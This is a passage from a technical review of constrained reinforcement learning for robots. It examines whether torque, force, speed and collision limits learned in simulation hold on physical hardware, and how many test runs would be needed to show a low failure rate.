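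*SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the hand-built simulator with a video model that predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action. A second component predicts the safety cost of those images, and constrained training uses these predictions. As in a hand-built simulator, crashes do no damage, but nobody has to program the physics of every object. However, the policy now depends on the video model's accuracy in the situations where data are scarcest. If the training videos contain few dropped glasses, the model may predict that a glass survives the fall, and the policy might not learn to handle it carefully.

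## Do learned policies keep their limits on physical robots?

Training on a physical robot is slow and can break it, so engineers usually train the policy in a simulator and then copy the network to the robot. Roboticists call this zero-shot transfer if the network isn't trained further on the robot. All the hardware trials in this section used zero-shot transfer, so training had enforced each limit only in simulation.

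### A small modelling error can multiply violations

A well-trained policy tends to take all the risk it is allowed, so it has little margin for errors in the simulator. Suppose a walking robot's motors should stay below 3 newton-metres (Nm) of torque. In simulation, the highest torque in each stride follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2.4 Nm and a standard deviation of 0.24 Nm, so 0.6% of strides exceed the limit. If the physical robot is heavier than its model and needs 10% more torque in every stride, 8.6% of strides exceed the limit, 14 times as many as in simulation.

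An inaccurate model of the robot's mass also contributed to the violations that remained on Muraccioli and colleagues' physical humanoid.

### Torque on a four-legged robot

Some of the most detailed violation figures come from Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 motors that should not apply more than 3 Nm. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained it without a Lagrange multiplier. Their method, constraints as terminations (CaT), reduces all the reward still to come whenever the simulated robot breaks a limit. The share it removes is:

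δ = max over i of p_i × min(1, excess_i / largest recent excess_i)

Here excess_i is how far the robot exceeds limit i, and p_i is the largest share of the reward that breaking this limit can remove. Suppose p_i is 0.25, a motor is 0.5 Nm over its limit, and the largest recent excess was 1 Nm. Then δ is 0.125, so the robot keeps 87.5% of the reward from that step onwards. The simulated robot continues walking, so it can learn to get back within the limit.

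Because the loss is a share of the reward, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the balance between reward and safety, as it would with a fixed penalty. But the designer chooses p_i, not the permitted violation rate, so the rate is known only after training. Setting p_i to 1 for every limit made learning fail completely. Chane-Sane and colleagues kept p_i at 1 for knee and body collisions and for foot forces, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other limits.

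The robot ran an obstacle course under four separately trained policies, with ten attempts per policy on each obstacle. One version of the method rewarded the robot for following speed commands, while the other made this another constraint. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of time that any motor's torque exceeded 3 Nm.

| Obstacle | Speed as reward: success | Speed as reward: time over limit | Speed as constraint: success | Speed as constraint: time over limit |
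|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| High platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |

The version with the higher average success rate also spent more time over the torque limit. The other version often did not attempt the hard part, walking sideways over the stairs, which may partly explain its low violation rate.

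On the physical robot, the version with a speed reward exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time on average, or 50 milliseconds in a ten-second crossing. Its rate in simulation was also 0.5%, but that was for policies trained and tested on flat ground, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how transfer to the robot affected violations. Whether the violations matter for a motor depends on how far the torque exceeded the limit, which the paper's success table doesn't report. In one recorded climb onto the platform, the torque stayed within the limit.

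The robot also relied on motion-capture cameras to track its position and a known map of the course to work out the height of the ground around it. It would lack both aids outside the laboratory. If it had to measure the stairs itself, it might place its feet badly and need more torque to recover.

In simulation, the rival constrained algorithm broke the torque limit 8% of the time, but Chane-Sane and colleagues reported no hardware test of it. They also had no version with a hand-tuned torque penalty. They credit two 2023 projects, one by Kim and colleagues and one on a wheeled four-legged robot, with safer policies and easier reward tuning, but say these required more complicated algorithms.

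Later work applies the same approach to other robots. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) caps the probability of breaking each limit while training a two-legged robot, Bolt, in simulation, then transfers the policy directly to the physical robot. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) explains why a policy has to learn some limits in training. A simulator can cap the torque it applies, but not the force with which the ground pushes back on a foot, so the policy has to learn to step gently.

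### Contact force on a robot arm

Ding and colleagues tested PPO-EAL, their augmented Lagrangian method, on a robot arm that had to push a gear onto a shaft and turn it until the teeth engaged. In simulation, they limited the contact force to 15 newtons and allowed the arm to exceed this at most 0.2% of the time. They varied the shaft's position and the control gains, and added noise to the position readings. The table gives the results on the physical arm, with force and time averaged over successful runs.

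| Method | Peak force | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 53.4 N | 9.1 s |
| PPO-EAL | 28.7 N | 11.3 s |
| PPO-EAL with momentum | 21.5 N | 9.3 s |

In 20 hardware tests, PPO-EAL succeeded 80% of the time and plain PPO 30%. When the shaft was outside the area used in training, PPO-EAL still succeeded about 80% of the time and plain PPO never did. Constrained training made the arm gentler and more reliable, and the momentum term reduced the peak force further.

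All three average peak forces are above the 15-newton limit. PPO-EAL's peaks had a standard deviation of 5.7 newtons, so by Cantelli's inequality at least 85% of its successful runs went over the limit at some moment. A very short spike is acceptable, because the constraint allows about 0.02 seconds above the limit in a run of 11.3 seconds. But Ding and colleagues don't report how long the force stayed above the limit, on the arm or in simulation, so we can't tell whether the policy met the constraint it was trained to meet.

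The averages also leave out the failed runs, where a jammed gear might have produced the largest forces. The omission affects plain PPO most, because it failed most often. PPO's reward contained no penalty for contact force, so the comparison shows the benefit of training the arm to limit force, but not whether a multiplier does this better than a well-chosen penalty.

### Limits on speed and position

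*SCoCaT* (2026) used a floating platform to imitate a spacecraft docking. The craft had to keep its target in view, turn slowly and stay within its action limits. The table compares plain PPO, CaT and the paper's new version of CaT, with four runs each.

| Method | Time without line of sight | Time turning too fast | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 85.5% | 59.2% | 4 of 4 |
| CaT | 12.1% | 62.8% | 0 of 4 |
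| SCoCaT | 15.3% | 68.2% | 3 of 4 |

Constrained training greatly improved the line of sight, but every method broke the turning limit most of the time. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the simulation and the platform, whose thrusters are either fully on or off and can fire at no more than 5 Hz. Suppose the shortest burst changes the turning speed by 0.1 radians per second. A policy that needs a correction of 0.02 can only do nothing or overshoot by 0.08. A policy trained with finer thruster control would keep overshooting on the platform, even if it stayed within the limit in simulation.

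Four runs are too few to rank the two constrained methods. The turning problem appeared under all three algorithms, so the choice of algorithm is unlikely to be the cause.

Timing was also a problem in *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which Kicki, Tateo and colleagues trained a Kuka arm to score goals at air hockey while keeping its mallet on the table and staying within its joint limits. Their policy plans each stroke in full before the arm moves, and each constraint has its own multiplier. The constraints are known formulas, so the program can calculate how to change a stroke to reduce a violation instead of estimating this from samples.

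With some prior knowledge of the task built in, the arm scored on nearly every attempt in simulation, but its success rate was much lower in 100 attempts on a physical table. Kicki and colleagues attribute the drop to disturbances on the table, imperfect motor control, and delays in sensing and command, none of which they had varied in training. They still consider the arm about as safe as it was in simulation. Its height errors were smaller than those of ATACOM, which builds limits into the available actions, possibly because a stroke planned in advance reacts less to noisy measurements.

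The researchers show the violations only in charts, without counts. The mallet also sometimes flipped over during fast strokes, and they suspect that high speed combined with small height errors caused this. An average height error would hardly reveal the problem, because the same error can be harmless at low speed.

Standard multiplier versions of PPO and TRPO performed poorly in the simulator, so the hardware comparison covered only the new method and ATACOM. The trial is therefore evidence for using multipliers in a planner that knows its constraints, but not for the more general method that learns from measured costs alone.

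### Collisions

The largest set of hardware trials here, on a wheeled robot, comes from *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* by He, Huang and colleagues (2026). They counted a step as unsafe if the robot was within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, and limited conditional value at risk so that the worst tenth of episodes could average at most ten unsafe steps. They trained the policy on a simulated TurtleBot3 among eight cylinders, then ran it 500 times on a different robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory with the same layout.

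| Measure | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States judged safe | 99.1% | 99.2% |

A collision rate of 8% means about 40 collisions. If the trials were independent, the true rate is probably between 6% and 11%, so the robot would exceed the limit of 0.05 per trip, which it appeared to meet easily in simulation. The simulated rate is less certain because it comes from five training runs tested on ten fixed routes.

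He and colleagues cite sensor noise and motor delays as reasons for the lower success rate, but still call the transfer successful, mainly because the last row of the table hardly changed. To calculate that row, a program takes each state the robot passed through and works out the range of actions the network might choose if its sensor readings were off by up to 0.01. It then tries nine actions from that range in a simple model of the robot's motion. If none of them leads to a collision before the next decision, the state counts as safe.

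This test can find weaknesses that average cost misses. In simulation, one of the comparison methods had a lower average cost than the new method but more collisions and fewer safe states. However, the test looks only one decision ahead, and a failure in any one of a trip's many states can be enough to cause a collision. Even on the physical trips that ended in a collision, 91% of states counted as safe. The share of safe states alone would not have revealed a nearly fivefold rise in collisions.

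He and colleagues did not report how many unsafe steps the physical Jackal robot took, so we don't know whether it met the limit used in training. In simulation, a robot trained with an ordinary multiplier method collided in 36% of episodes. The paper gives no hardware collision rates for the other methods, so we can't tell how much of the new method's advantage carried over to the Jackal.

Lee, Heo and colleagues also used a Jackal in *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles and moving pedestrians. Like Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' policy, theirs takes λ as an input, and it is trained with a new random λ in each episode. After training, the program searches for the λ whose predicted cost matches the limit. The search is quick because the cost of the best policy never rises as λ rises, so if the predicted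 cost is too high at λ = 10, the program only needs to try larger values.

The table gives the total cost per episode in a simulation without pedestrians, in one with four pedestrians, and on the robot. TRC, like CPO, restricts each policy update.

| Method | No pedestrians | Four pedestrians | Physical robot | Return on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic with a PID multiplier | 19.8 | 83.8 | 27.6 | 26.1 |
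| CPO | 18.4 | 81.4 | 27.5 | 22.8 |
| Off-policy TRC | 12.0 | 69.8 | 17.6 | 27.4 |
| New method | 16.1 | 68.4 | 3.7 | 25.0 |

On the robot, the new method's cost was about a fifth of the next lowest, with a similar return. The paper does not report how many physical runs each average covers or how much the runs varied, so this is not strong evidence for adjusting λ after training. If there were only a few runs, one pedestrian stepping in front of the robot could account for much of the difference. The paper also gives no cost limit for the Jackal and no number of collisions.

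### How many runs would be enough?

A torque limit is much easier to check than a collision limit because the same running time gives far more data. At 50 readings a second, ten minutes of walking gives 30,000 readings. If the violation rate is 0.5%, about 150 of them are over the limit. Neighbouring readings are not independent, but an engineer could soon notice if the rate doubled. If the robot in the room takes 30 seconds per crossing, ten minutes gives only 20 crossings and, at a collision probability of 0.05 per crossing, one collision on average.

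For rare failures, the 3/n rule estimates how many perfect runs a test needs. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact number of runs needed is the smallest n that makes this chance less than 5%. A perfect record over that many runs rules out a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure | Time at five minutes a run |
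|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 runs if the robot never fails and 93 if it fails once.

A robot can also meet the limit and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 4%, it meets a 5% limit but has only a 9% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. At a true rate of 1%, the chance is still only 55%. An engineer who wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a robot much safer than the limit requires, or a longer test that allows some failures.

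Solo-12 climbed the stairs forwards in all 40 attempts, ten with each of four policies. Taken together, the attempts put the failure rate below about 7% with 95% confidence. But an engineer would install only one policy, and ten successes show only that its failure rate is below 26%.

Simulation can provide far more runs. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports no violation of any hard limit in 5,000 episodes, which puts the violation rate below 0.06% for the simulated robot on the terrain tested. The robot broke its softer limits more often on harder ground, and the share of time it spent over one of them rose from 11.7% on the easiest hills to 15.1% on the hardest. Hardware results are also limited to the conditions tested, so 2,995 perfect crossings of an empty room would be little evidence that a robot is safe in a room with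 children in it.

### Allowing for the difference

Engineers often randomise simulator properties such as friction, mass and sensor noise between episodes, so that the policy can't rely on one exact set of values. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) found that several methods with high success rates in simulation did not transfer reliably to hardware. Policies that did transfer often had higher success rates on the physical robot than in simulation, because the randomised simulation was harder than reality. The paper measured task success, not violations, but a simulated violation rate could overstate the real one for the same reason.

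With randomisation, an ordinary constraint limits the average risk over all the simulated versions, so an individual robot can still exceed its limit. Suppose the short route past the cabinet has a collision probability of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, depending on how slippery the floor is. If training uses each version equally often, the average is 0.10, and the best policy again takes the short route on 4/9 of crossings. On the most slippery floor, its risk is 0.072, over the limit of 0.05. The engineer would need a limit for the worst version, or a policy that can detect a slippery floor and change its route.

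Training with a tighter limit leaves a margin for such errors. In the room, a limit of about 0.036 on the middle version would keep the risk at 0.05 on the most slippery floor, but the robot would take the short route less often, and its return would fall from −15.56 to −17.14. In simulation, Ding and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a torque limit of 75 Nm, 6% below the physically infeasible 80 Nm, and a joint-speed limit of 6 radians per second, 25% below the infeasible 8. A 6% margin would not have been enough for the walking robot that needed 10% more torque than its model.

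The engineer has to choose the margin before knowing how wrong the simulator is. A short hardware test can help with torque, because ten minutes of readings would reveal a 10% difference from the simulator. Estimating the collision rate would take longer, because the engineer would have to wait for enough collisions to happen.

The policy can also continue to learn on the robot. The multiplier then responds to measured violations, so it can correct for errors in the simulator. This works well for frequent, mild violations, such as a motor slightly exceeding its torque limit, but badly for collisions, because the robot has to keep colliding for the multiplier to respond. As a partial solution, Kicki and colleagues suggest that their planner could check each stroke before the arm moves and reject the worst ones. Ding and colleagues did not fine-tune their policy on the arm, and they acknowledge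 that their results therefore depend heavily on an accurate simulation.

Lee, Heo and colleagues' search for λ also lets a robot adapt, without changing the network. In a simulated test with 12 hazards, up from eight in training, choosing λ from the robot's latest observations rather than stored training data lowered the cost from 36.6 to 33.2 and the return from 13.4 to 11.1. The search relies on a cost critic trained in simulation, so if the critic underestimates the danger of a slippery floor, the search will set λ too low.

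### Evidence for deployment

None of the hardware results from Chane-Sane, Ding, He, Kicki or Lee and their colleagues includes a comparison of a multiplier and a hand-tuned penalty on the same robot, with the same limit and enough runs to compare their violation rates. An engineer choosing between the two methods would want that comparison.

Safety standards for machines require a different kind of evidence and much lower failure rates. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems, grades a function such as an emergency stop by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour. One of its stricter grades, performance level d, requires a probability below one in a million. Showing this by running one machine without a failure would take about three million hours, or 340 years.

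Manufacturers instead calculate the figure from component failure rates, the use of duplicate parts and the system's ability to detect its own faults. This works for a relay that wears out at a known rate. But a neural network can give a dangerous command while every component is working, because it has met a situation its training did not cover, and component data can't predict how often that will happen.

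He and colleagues don't relate their 500 trials to any such standard. Trials like theirs could more realistically be used to test a policy on a robot that also has a conventional emergency stop and speed limiter. Engineers could assess the stop and limiter by the usual methods, and use the trials to measure how often the learned policy makes them necessary.
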